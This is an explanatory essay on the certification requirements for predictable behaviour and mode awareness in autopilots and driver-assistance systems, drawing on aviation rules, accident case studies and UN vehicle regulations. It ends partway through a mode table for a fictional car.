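# Predictability and mode awareness in the certification of autonomous control systems

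## What certifiers mean by predictable behaviour and mode awareness

Autonomous control systems steer aircraft, cars, ships and weapons for minutes or hours at a time without a person moving the controls, but a pilot, driver or remote operator usually remains responsible. Certification is the process of establishing, normally before a system enters service, that it meets a set of safety requirements. Many of those requirements deal with failures, such as how often a sensor may break or what happens when a computer stops. The requirements for predictable behaviour and mode awareness deal with the hazard that a system works as its designers intended while the person responsible for it misunderstands what it is doing or will do next.

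### Forms of certification

A public authority has to approve the design of a large civil aircraft. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The maker, as applicant, has to show that the design complies with the rules, and the authority has to agree before it issues a type certificate. A later change to the design reopens at least part of the process. Cars in the EU and many other countries go through a comparable procedure called type approval.

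American carmakers certify their own vehicles by declaring that they meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve vehicles before sale, but it tests some that are already on the market, investigates defects and can order recalls. Civil authorities normally have no say over military systems. The armed service or defence ministry that orders a system sets the requirements, judges the trials and accepts delivery, so the customer, examiner and user all belong to the same organisation.

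The form of certification matters a good deal for a requirement such as "predictable". Whether a pilot can predict an autopilot is partly a matter of judgement, unlike a stopping distance, which comes out much the same whoever measures it. Under type certification, the applicant and the authority can argue about that judgement before anyone buys the aircraft. When a maker certifies its own product, nobody outside the company challenges its judgement until there is a defect investigation or a lawsuit.

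### Modes, and how people lose track of them

A mode is a state in which a control system follows a particular set of goals and rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. For example, a hypothetical but typical adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and brakes for slower cars ahead. Pressing its "+" button raises the chosen speed by 1 km/h in active mode, but in standby mode it switches the control back on at the last chosen speed. Suppose a driver leaves the motorway with the control in standby and 110 km/h still stored. In a village, at 50 km/h, the driver presses "+", thinking the control is active and expecting the speed to rise to 51 km/h, but the car accelerates towards 110 km/h.

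The driver's mistake is mode confusion, which means believing the system is in one mode when it is in another. The acceleration is an automation surprise, an event in which the system does something its user did not expect or fails to do something the user did expect. Mode awareness means knowing the current mode and what it implies for the system's behaviour and the user's own duties. A driver who can read "standby" on the dashboard but does not realise that the car will no longer brake for traffic lacks mode awareness.

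An armed mode is not yet controlling the vehicle but will take over when a stated condition occurs. A pilot climbing to 10,000 feet typically has one autopilot mode flying the climb and another armed to level the aircraft off. The second mode takes over close to 10,000 feet. This is an indirect mode change, which the system makes without a direct command from the user at that moment. The pilot requested it some minutes earlier and should be expecting it.

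Other indirect changes happen without such preparation. Suppose the cruise control software drops to standby whenever the traction control acts. A wheel slips for half a second on wet paint, and the dashboard icon turns from green to grey. Such a signal, whether by light, sound, touch or text, is called a mode annunciation. The driver, whose feet are off the pedals, misses it, and the car fails to slow down for the traffic ahead.

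The car's software is deterministic, so the same inputs in the same state always produce the same output. Its mode logic is short, and an engineer with the code could say with certainty what the car would do after the slip. The driver had an icon, a half-remembered manual and some weeks in which the control had always braked. For a certifier of such systems, predictability is how well a given person, with the information available to them, can say in advance what the system will do. The same car can therefore be perfectly predictable to its engineer and unpredictable to its owner, and a proof that the software is deterministic does not show that the owner can predict what it will do. A system with some internal randomness can still be predictable, provided that the variation makes no difference to anything its operator has to plan for.

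### The aviation rule

Section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations makes this idea law for transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. The current text, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the applicant to show that qualified and trained crew members can safely perform every task associated with the equipment's intended function. Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information for those tasks. Paragraph (b) requires both to be clear and usable, and to make the crew aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. Under paragraph (c), "operationally-relevant behavior" must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must enable the crew "to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". Paragraph (d) requires means of managing the crew errors that a designer can reasonably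 expect in service.

An advisory working group on human factors recommended the rule in June 2004, and EASA adopted it before the FAA did. The FAA published its proposal in the Federal Register (2011) and the final text in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). On the same day it issued an advisory circular with the same title, AC 25.1302-1 (2013). The circular describes means of compliance, which are methods the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a requirement. Applicants may propose other methods, and the FAA may ask for more if it finds that following the circular would leave a design short of the rule.

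The FAA's notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register uses "behaviour" to mean the function of the equipment as a crew member perceives it. Behaviour is operationally relevant when the equipment's logic, controls and displays together affect how the crew plan or operate. The underlying functional logic is a separate matter for the engineer, and the crew need not know most of it.

Behaviour is "predictable" if a qualified crew can know what the system is doing and why, and what it will do in foreseeable circumstances in response to their actions or a changing situation. In one passage of the FAA's circular, a crew must be able to "retain" enough information to meet this test, but in a later passage of the same chapter they should "have" it. The first wording lets an applicant rely on the crew's training and memory, while the second suggests that the display should provide the information.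 The circular hints at a limit on relying on training, because the FAA now considers it often inappropriate to accept designs known to cause errors and expect training or procedures to deal with them, as certifiers used to do.

The word "unambiguous" covers cases like the "+" button. The FAA accepts that one action may have different effects in different modes. For example, an autopilot's response to the selection of a new mode can depend on the mode already active. But the rule requires a design that leaves the crew in no doubt about the result. A cruise control that displayed "resume 110" next to the button before the driver pressed it would have a much better case for compliance than one with a grey icon.

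To intervene, the crew must be able to recognise that they need to act, choose an action, carry it out and check that it worked. In the circular's example, air traffic control assigns a new altitude. To comply, pilots need to know which modes are active, which ways of reaching the altitude are available in the aircraft's current state, how to select one, and how to tell that the aircraft is responding. The pilots' union ALPA wanted the rule to also promote designs that keep crews actively involved in control. The FAA declined to require this for all systems because of the workload it might impose, but agreed that crews must be able to see in time that they need to intervene.

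Paragraph (b) already covers clarity and legibility, and earlier rules dealt with the position and movement of controls. But service experience had shown that some automated systems depended on logical states and mode transitions that crews did not understand or expect, and that such designs had contributed to accidents. A better display solves only part of this problem. If the logic has forty transitions and a pilot can keep only ten in mind, many of them will still surprise the pilot, even if the display reports each one accurately. The circular therefore recommends that designers consider the logic and the interface together.

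### What the guidance adds

Much of the circular turns the general terms into features an examiner can look for. The design should be simple. The display should identify the current mode at all times, and uncommanded changes to an active or armed mode should be indicated clearly enough for the crew to notice. The crew should be able to arm or disengage a mode in the same way whatever mode the system is in. Displays for automated systems should give recognisable feedback on the crew's inputs and on transitions between states, and should give the crew enough information to answer three questions: "What is it doing?", "What is it trying to do?" and "What is it going to do next?" The last is the hardest to answer from an ordinary mode label, which describes only the present.

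The FAA scrutinises a feature more closely the more tightly it depends on other systems, the more complex it is from the crew's point of view, and the newer it is. The applicant must also state the feature's purpose in enough detail for the FAA to judge it. "Enhance situation awareness" is too vague, since a terrain display and a primary flight display both do that in quite different ways.

There is no numerical pass mark for crew error. Engineers can often calculate the probability of a component failure and compare it with a limit, but the FAA holds that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors. It also holds that a criterion for error frequency in an evaluation is not feasible. An evaluation without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy.

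Europe's version, CS 25.1302, appears with a neighbouring rule in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Its paragraph (c) matches the American one except for spelling. Its paragraph (d) differs slightly in assuming a crew acting in good faith, whereas the FAA lists exceptions (malice, recklessness, duress) intended to have the same effect. A parallel rule for small helicopters, in EASA's *CS 27.1301 Function and installation*, requires means of managing errors but omits the qualification "to the extent practicable". The newer guidance in EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* expands the evidence of a problem beyond outright errors to include hesitation, doubt and trouble finding information. A pilot's hesitation can therefore reveal a possible design fault even if the pilot then acts correctly.

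### How firm the standard is

Cessna, the aircraft maker, objected in the consultation that authorities had little experience with such "highly subjective criteria" and would come to different conclusions. The FAA replied that differences arise from the lack of any criteria, and that practice would refine the methods. Cessna was at least partly right. In 2018 the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities took up the rule jointly, through the Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft (CATA), because they were interpreting and applying it differently on real projects. CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018) records that EASA did most of its assessment during development, on equipment that was not yet final, while the FAA preferred to keep the right to evaluate the finished version. Some applicants had also looked only at workload.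 The authorities rightly agreed that this is not enough. A pilot with a light workload can still be wrong about the mode. The authorities settled on common methods of gathering evidence but did not try to define "predictable" more closely.

Cessna also objected that pilots with different backgrounds perceive the same equipment differently, and asked what level of training the rule presumes. The FAA said that it presumes at least the minimum qualifications for the operation, and that the rule does not directly address habits carried over from other aircraft. This keeps certification manageable, but it also means that "predictable" means predictable to a somewhat idealised pilot.

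A more awkward limit for autonomous systems is that the FAA's circular excludes from paragraph (c) what it calls automatic systems, which run with little or no human interaction. Its examples are digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which reduce side-to-side swings of the nose. The exclusion is sensible for a yaw damper because pilots don't plan their actions around it. But a self-driving vehicle may need almost no interaction for an hour, and then its user may have to understand it very well. Anyone adapting the aviation wording for other vehicles would do better to base the exclusion on whether a person must act on a prediction of the system's behaviour than on how often that person uses the controls.

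### Whose understanding matters

Section 25.1302 protects one kind of user, the trained crew member in a cockpit seat. The FAA's later *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) goes some way towards separating roles by classifying individual tasks rather than whole aircraft. Assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but the pilot can perform the task and must do so in conditions the automation cannot handle. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so it must cope with every possible operating condition. Under the framework, pilots also have to predict the automation's behaviour early enough to intervene.

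Outside the cockpit the list of people is longer, and their needs differ with their duties.

| Person | Duty | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Supervises the automation and takes over where necessary | The active and armed modes, the next change, and what each available command would do now |
| Supervising driver | Watches the road and the system without a break | That this duty still applies, which tasks remain with the driver, and whether the system has dropped out |
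| Fallback user | Need not supervise, but must take control when the system issues a request, called a transition demand | Whether it is safe to look away now, how to recognise the request, how much time it allows, and what the vehicle does if nobody responds |
| Remote operator | Supervises or assists from elsewhere, perhaps with several vehicles at once | Which vehicle is in which mode, how old the displayed information is, and what happens if the link fails |
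| Weapon operator | Decides whether to activate the weapon and, where possible, whether to stop it | What it may strike, where and for how long, and the point after which a command to stop has no effect |
| Bystander | None towards the system | Whether the vehicle is about to move, turn or give way |

Under the aviation rule, certifiers can assume that pilots have been trained and checked on the particular equipment, but a supervising driver may have rented the car that morning. A bystander has no training or display and can rely only on the vehicle's movement and any external signals. An interface that works for a pilot may therefore fail with a driver, even if the underlying logic is identical. Roles can also change during a journey. A driver may have to supervise in town, become a fallback user on the motorway and have to supervise again at the exit. A driver who misses that last change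 may still be looking at a phone when the car needs supervision.

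## What past automation surprises show

The aviation rule on predictable behaviour grew out of research and accident investigations that began decades before a working group recommended it in 2004. In the 1970s many engineers hoped to remove human error from the cockpit by automating the tasks in which it occurred. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA doubted that this would work. They thought the question had become whether engineers should automate a cockpit task, not whether they could, and they suspected that airliners might already have more automation than was best for safety.

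Wiener and Curry's evidence was a handful of short case histories. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft spiralled slowly into the ground, although an altitude chime had sounded. In a less serious incident, an aircraft levelled off automatically with its throttles at idle, and its speed fell almost to the stall before anyone added power. Wiener and Curry could not tell whether the pilots had been using the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, or had merely expected it to act. The same doubt arose about the 2013 accident in San Francisco.

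They did not oppose automation itself. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which Congress made compulsory in 1974, with greatly reducing crashes into terrain, despite its many false alarms. Their first design guideline was that the system's workings should be easy for the operator to interpret.

### From incidents to a pattern

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings named the problem "automation surprises". Sarter and Woods watched airline crews in full-mission simulators and compared what they saw with surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. Woods and Sarter (1998) brought the results together in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. A surprise starts with a mismatch between what the crew think the automation will do and what it is set up to do. A wrong input or an indirect mode change can cause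 this mismatch. Crews seldom discover it from the displays and usually notice only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started its descent. By then there may not be much time left.

Woods and Sarter found the risk of surprise greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and feedback about its present and future activity is weak. A certifier can address each condition, but through different people. Engineers control the logic and the feedback, while the mental model depends largely on training that the airline pays for. Training managers told the researchers that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

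The Nagoya crash of 1994 prompted the FAA to examine the whole fleet. For its report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a team of officials and researchers studied airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, and heard concerns about mode awareness on all of them. Pilots could use at least five modes to descend. None of the airlines that commented on this needed all the available modes, but each had been requested by at least one airline. The displays signalled a change by drawing a box around the new mode or flashing it for a few seconds, which pilots easily missed when they were looking elsewhere.

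Someone suggested to the team that manufacturers could simplify the display by no longer showing brief transitional modes such as altitude capture. The team disagreed because such a mode can change how the aircraft responds to the crew. It also observed that the existing design rules dealt mainly with crew workload, and recommended that authorities evaluate whether a design induces errors as well. Section 25.1302 later filled much of that gap.

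The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) updated the 1996 study with data from accidents, incidents and normal flights. The working group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers. Design and training had improved a great deal since then, but mode confusion still occurred. The group recommended better training and procedures in the near term. In the longer term, it wanted fewer and simpler modes from the pilot's point of view, and clearer feedback when one mode changes to another.

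### How often pilots are surprised, and by what

In a 2017 survey by de Boer and Hurts, pilots reported about three automation surprises a year each, none with severe consequences (summarised by Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues in *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*). A survey of 145 airline pilots by Joris Field found an average of two mode confusions a year (described in *Automation Surprise*, on the news site Avi-Go). The two figures are compatible, since mode confusion is only one source of surprise. Both depend on memory and on each pilot's idea of what counts, so I would trust them only as orders of magnitude. Even so, at three a year each, 2,000 pilots at one airline would report 6,000 surprises annually. The number of separate events would be somewhat lower, because two pilots in the same cockpit can report the same one.

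Field's respondents named vertical navigation (VNAV), in which a computer calculates and flies the climb or descent from a stored flight plan, as the greatest source of confusion. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe help to explain why in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave 202 airline pilots written accounts of a properly working system that had surprised its crew and asked for every explanation the pilots could think of. Of the 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable, all answered the question about take-off and 89 answered each of the others.

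| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline | It approached the beam too sharply or too fast to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | It had already entered altitude capture, which ignored the new selection | 49% |
| Climbed straight ahead after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot does not turn below a certain height | 48% |
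| Kept its heading after the pilot entered a change of runway | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% |
| Missed height restrictions on a correctly programmed VNAV descent | The descent depended on position, height and speed, in a calculation hidden from the pilot | 21% |

Most of the respondents could work out why the aircraft overshot a radio beam, because a pilot flying by hand can do the same, but altitude capture has no equivalent in manual flying. The captains had flown nearly 11,000 hours on average and the first officers about 2,400, but neither hours nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted the quality of the answers. This weakens the case of any applicant who relies on experience to fill the gaps in a design. Some pilots may have been answering about equipment they did not fly, which would lower the scores. But they already knew what the aircraft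 had done, and predicting it beforehand, as the aviation rule requires, would probably have been harder.

Other studies looked at what happens during a surprise. Meyer and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which Dehais and Peysakhovich gave pilots in a flight simulator a conflict they could have solved by turning one knob to reduce the selected speed. Most got stuck. Their eyes jumped around the panel without settling on the relevant information, and many kept switching the autopilot off and on. In interviews by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 20 pilots described 48 surprises. Some involved disturbances that built up slowly while the autopilot kept working, until it suddenly disconnected.

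### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg at night flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot had two descent modes, one that held a flight path angle in degrees and one that held a vertical speed in feet per minute. The crew set both targets with the same knob and switched modes with a separate button. The approach required an angle of about 3.3 degrees, which the panel would have shown as "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, the panel showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", without the last two zeros.

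An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. A reasonable ground speed for an approach is 140 knots, or about 14,180 feet per minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so at that speed the aircraft should have descended at about 820 feet per minute. With the same two digits in vertical speed mode, it would descend at 3,300 feet per minute, four times as fast and on a path of about 13 degrees. It would lose 2,000 feet in 36 seconds instead of nearly two and a half minutes.

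The aircraft descended at roughly 3,300 feet per minute, and the French commission of inquiry could not establish with certainty why. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or set the wrong value, and highly unlikely, though not impossible, that the control panel was faulty. In 1996 the FAA reported only that some people believed the similarity of the displays had played a major role in the accident and in several incidents like it. Many later accounts present the mix-up as established fact, which the inquiry did not. If the commission's preferred explanation is right, the crew believed they had selected a gentle descent while the panel correctly showed a steep one, and the two displays differed only in a mode label and a decimal point.

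### Nagoya, 1994

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission described the sequence of events in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever on the throttles. This engaged go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its glide path. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active, but kept trying to land.

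The autopilot was now commanding a climb while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, pushed the control column forward to descend. Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. It moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains that the autopilot countered them by driving the whole tailplane towards its nose-up limit. The two inputs partly cancelled out for a while, which hid how far out of balance the aircraft had become.

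As the angle between the wing and the oncoming air increased, an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to go around after all. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain had noticed that go-around mode was active and had told the first officer to disengage it, so this was not a simple case of mode confusion. But the pilots did not adequately understand the mode change or what happened when a pilot pushed against the autopilot, which the commission attributed partly to unclear manuals from Airbus. The display could show the correct mode without showing that the tailplane was moving against the pilots' inputs, and no warning alerted them directly to the imbalance. The commission had to infer exactly what the mode display showed, and labelled its reconstruction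 "assumed".

The commission described a chain or combination of twelve factors, from the position of the go lever to poor coordination between the pilots, and did not single out any one as decisive. Airbus had already developed a modification that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but it had not classed the modification as mandatory, and the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

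### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high as it approached San Francisco in good weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash that followed in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

1. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb.
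2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the autothrottle in this way switched it to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
3. He lowered the nose. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.
4. At 500 feet the speed had fallen to the correct 137 knots and was still dropping. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700.
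5. The crew became aware of the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but began to go around only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit the seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, and expected automatic speed control that he had unintentionally turned off. The mode label, HOLD, was not much help to him, because it sounds as if the system is holding the speed when it actually leaves the thrust levers where they are. Boeing had designed the aircraft's low-airspeed alert for cruising flight, and it came too late to be useful so close to the ground.

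The autothrottle's link to the flight director, which displays steering guidance, is even harder to defend, because few pilots would guess that turning off that display could restore speed control. Each pilot had a flight director switch. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. The crew switched them off, more or less following an informal company practice, but never had both off together.

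The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, only as contributing factors. Boeing maintained, in a statement included in AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*, that all the aircraft's systems had performed as designed. That is true, but a system can perform as designed and still behave in ways that pilots don't predict. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA's Stephen Boyd told a hearing that similar logic in the Boeing 787 had surprised one of the agency's test pilots, who believed that the autothrottle would "wake up" as the speed decayed.

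### Four mechanisms and the requirements they suggest

Sorting these events by mechanism is more useful to a certifier than by who made the mistake, because a requirement can apply to a mechanism before anyone makes a mistake with it. The wording below is a first attempt, and each item would still need a test and a limit.

| Mechanism | Example | Requirement that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
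| The same input has different effects | Strasbourg | When a user sets a target, the display shows its unit and its practical result. Users can tell any two modes apart without relying on a decimal point or small label. |
| Indirect mode change | Tarom A310, Paris-Orly, 1994 | The applicant lists every mode change that can occur without a direct command and shows that users notice each one, and know what it means, in time to act. |
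| Silent loss of a protection | Asiana 214 | If automation stops controlling speed, height or separation, it alerts the user to the lost function, unless the user has deliberately switched off that function. |
| Automation resists the human | Nagoya | A firm, sustained input on the main controls makes the automation give way. It must not build up an opposing force that the user cannot see. |

At Strasbourg, a panel that showed the resulting flight path would have helped with either crew error the commission thought probable, because mode confusion and a wrongly set value would both have produced a visibly steep line. It might not have helped if the panel itself had been faulty.

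The Tarom aircraft exceeded the speed limit for its flap setting, which triggered a mode change that nobody had selected, and the aircraft then stalled. The FAA also describes a subtler case on Boeing aircraft. If the speed strays too far during a VNAV descent, the label changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD", and the aircraft stops following the planned path. If a rule only required an indication, an applicant could comply by pointing to those three letters, so the requirement has to be about what users notice.

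An event can belong in more than one row. Asiana's autothrottle changed mode indirectly, which removed a protection. It changed mode because it gave way when the pilot moved the levers by hand, something the Nagoya autopilot failed to do. A certifier who wrote only the last requirement in the table could therefore approve the Asiana design. Automation has to give way when a person overrides it and also make clear what it has stopped doing.

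Automation that counteracted pilots' inputs was also central to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Outside commercial aviation, misunderstood automation or displays contributed to the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, the loss of X-15 flight 3-65 and the shooting down of friendly aircraft by Patriot missile batteries.

### Whether surprises are an acceptable price

An airline manager could reasonably object that this effort targets a side effect of automation, which saves lives. In 1996 the FAA found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, and in 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported the lowest accident rate on record. If pilots have a few harmless surprises a year as a result of automation, that may seem acceptable, and redesigning a proven system brings its own risks.

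The safety record supports part of this argument. Automation has very probably prevented more accidents than it has caused, and a return to manual flying would be a mistake. But the working group also credited training, procedures, professional skill and better data for the improvement in safety, so the accident rate cannot show how much of it came from automation, let alone from automation's confusing parts.

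The benefits and surprises of automation often come from different features, which designers can separate. The ground proximity warning system prevented crashes without adding any mode in which the aircraft flew itself, and Air Inter had not fitted it to the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. Airbus later changed the panel to show all four digits of vertical speed but kept both descent modes. The Nagoya modification would have left the automatic go-around available. In San Francisco, the autothrottle had a mode that would have maintained the speed, but the pilot's actions had put it in a different one. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said both that automation had made aviation safer (quoted in Military Aerospace's *NTSB*) and that its designers had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types" (quoted in WGBH's *NTSB*, 2014).

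Separation has its limits. Boeing warned after Asiana 214 that a design change can have unintended consequences, and the tension between giving way and keeping a protection shows that this was not just an excuse. Mauro and colleagues go further, arguing that designers cannot substantially reduce the automation's complexity, because the flying environment is complex, and that pilots therefore need deeper training. They may be right about VNAV, where the calculation that confuses pilots also saves fuel and keeps the aircraft on its planned path. Their argument is less convincing for a flight director switch that changes the speed control. A certifier can ask the applicant to state the purpose of each surprising behaviour and reject any behaviour for which the applicant can name none.

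Pilots also deserve some of the credit for the low number of accidents. Woods and Sarter found that crews and airlines constantly made up for clumsy automation with private tricks, cautionary notes and bans on certain modes. Drivers have few such safeguards and may have only a second or two to work out what the car is doing, so a rate of surprise that two pilots can handle could do far more harm on the road.

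## Documenting what the system will do

Reviewers can reject a surprising behaviour only if they know about it, so the applicant needs an expected-behaviour document. This document describes everything one version of the system does, in terms of what the user sees and does. It starts with the operational design domain, which is the road, weather, speed and other conditions that engineers designed the system for. It then covers every mode, what starts and ends each one, and every message the system can give. It also describes what happens after failures and at and beyond the system's limits, and identifies which limits the system cannot detect.

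The expected-behaviour document should be as complete as an engineering specification should be, but written from the driver's viewpoint, like a user manual. Makers already write both of these, but much of the specification concerns signals and software states that no driver sees, and the manual's writers leave out whatever they think unlikely or confusing. For each mode, the writers of the new document should also state what happens if the driver does nothing, which is easy to forget.

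### A model from road vehicles

UN Regulation No 171 (R171) governs the type approval of systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Its original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), contains most of what a writer needs to document what such a system will do.

In off mode, the system cannot assist the driver. In on mode, the driver has requested assistance, and the system is either active, meaning it is assisting, or in stand-by, meaning it produces no steering or speed commands. R171 calls a system in stand-by passive if it could become active immediately, and inactive if something prevents this, such as a missing lane marking or an unfastened seat belt. Each new engine start puts the system in off mode, and only a deliberate action by the driver switches it on.

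The document should treat the passive and inactive states separately, even though R171's list of required status messages mentions only stand-by. The activation button starts the assistance only in the passive state, but a driver may not be able to tell the two states apart because the car does nothing in either. Braking and accelerating also affect speed control differently. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action, but it resumes by itself after the driver accelerates.

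Paragraph 5.1.2 requires the manufacturer to "implement strategies to ensure mode awareness" and to avoid overreliance. The manufacturer demonstrates this by meeting the detailed rules on messages, driver monitoring and warnings. A camera can check where drivers are looking, but the regulation's introduction states that monitoring cannot directly assess whether their minds are on the task. An authority could therefore find that a car complies without direct evidence that drivers know which mode it is in.

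### Limits, including those the system cannot detect

R171 is more demanding about system boundaries, the limits within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist. Under paragraph 5.3.5, the manufacturer has to document:

- which boundaries the system can detect, and how
- how it notifies the driver when the car approaches, reaches or exceeds a boundary
- how it ends its assistance
- what it does if it remains active beyond a boundary
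- which boundaries it cannot detect, and why it is still safe

If the system detects that it has exceeded a boundary, it must go into stand-by and notify the driver immediately. A driver who has seen this a few times will probably expect it at every boundary. But at a boundary the system cannot detect, it stays active and the display looks normal. If the system cannot detect ice, "not for use on ice" is an instruction to the driver, and the document should list it among the driver's duties as well as in the design domain.

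A standard form in the regulation covers road events such as toll stations, roadworks and the end of a motorway. For each event, the manufacturer states whether the event is a boundary and whether the system will be unable to respond, will respond once it detects the event, or can warn the driver early. A driver could use these answers with little change.

The wording of R171 shows how far to rely on each statement. "The system shall" means that the system must always behave as stated. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances that make the behaviour impossible or inappropriate, and "shall be designed to" means that the authority has to examine the design because tests alone cannot establish compliance. R171 requires only that the system "shall aim to" detect boundaries, so any promised boundary warning depends on detection that may fail. An expected-behaviour document should make the same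 distinctions, especially for components that learn their behaviour from training data.

A manufacturer may declare that its system avoids a stationary vehicle at up to a certain speed if the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority's basic track test consists of two runs, plus a third if one of them fails, and the system needs two successes. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing is *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A system that succeeds 90% of the time passes 97% of the time, but one that succeeds only 70% of the time still passes 78% of the time. The track test alone is therefore weak evidence for the 90% claim, but the authority can demand more runs and must also see the manufacturer's own evidence.

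The system enters a different mode when it fails than when it reaches a boundary. If a failure affects the whole system, the system switches off and displays a warning. If it affects only some features, the others may continue, provided that the display shows which ones remain. Losing steering assistance to a blocked sensor can feel to the driver much like losing it in roadworks, but the driver can restore it with the button only in the second case, after passing the roadworks. The manufacturer must specify the warning for each failure condition, and list and explain every other message.

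The authority tests some of the declared functions, and the results must match the manufacturer's description. The formal documents must remain available for at least ten years after production ends, so that investigators can compare what a car did in a later crash with what its maker said it would do.

### Changes since 2024

Governments have amended R171 several times. A supplement to the original text took effect on 12 June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A revised version, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). R171 now also covers hands-free driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, according to the German Road Safety Council (DVR, 2025). The treaty record opened by the United Nations (2024) lists further amendments dated January and June 2026.

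GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that governments also adopted a 02 series in June 2026. It covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Countries normally have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so this series is very unlikely to have taken effect before the end of 2026. Two more supplements were due for a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

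During the drafting of the 02 series, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. In the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and does not correct safety deficiencies in the one before. This reply doesn't really answer the question. Norway also feared that the extensions would bring supervised systems too close to automated driving.

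A new version of the regulation can change what a driver should expect. The 2024 text left the specific requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, so a driver with a car approved under it could expect to command or confirm every lane change in normal driving. The expected-behaviour document should therefore name the version of the regulation as well as that of the software.

### A worked example: the Linden

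The Linden is a fictional car with two driving systems. Assist steers and controls speed on roads with lane markings, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver holds the wheel and supervises. Pilot drives the car on motorways at up to 110 km/h, in dry weather or light rain, when the temperature is above 3 °C. The driver does not have to supervise Pilot.

Assist would come under R171 and Pilot under UN Regulation No 157. In the original text of No 157, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, the system performs the driving task instead of the driver and manages all situations, including failures, although the driver can override it at any time. The legal difference is large, but Mütze (2024) points out in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that an ordinary citizen would see very little difference between two such systems on a motorway. The Linden has both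 systems, so its driver can confuse them.

| Mode | Starts when | Ends when | Driver's duty | What the driver may expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | The driver starts the car or presses the main switch, or a failure disables Assist | The driver presses the main switch again | Drive | The car does not steer or control its speed, but emergency braking still works |
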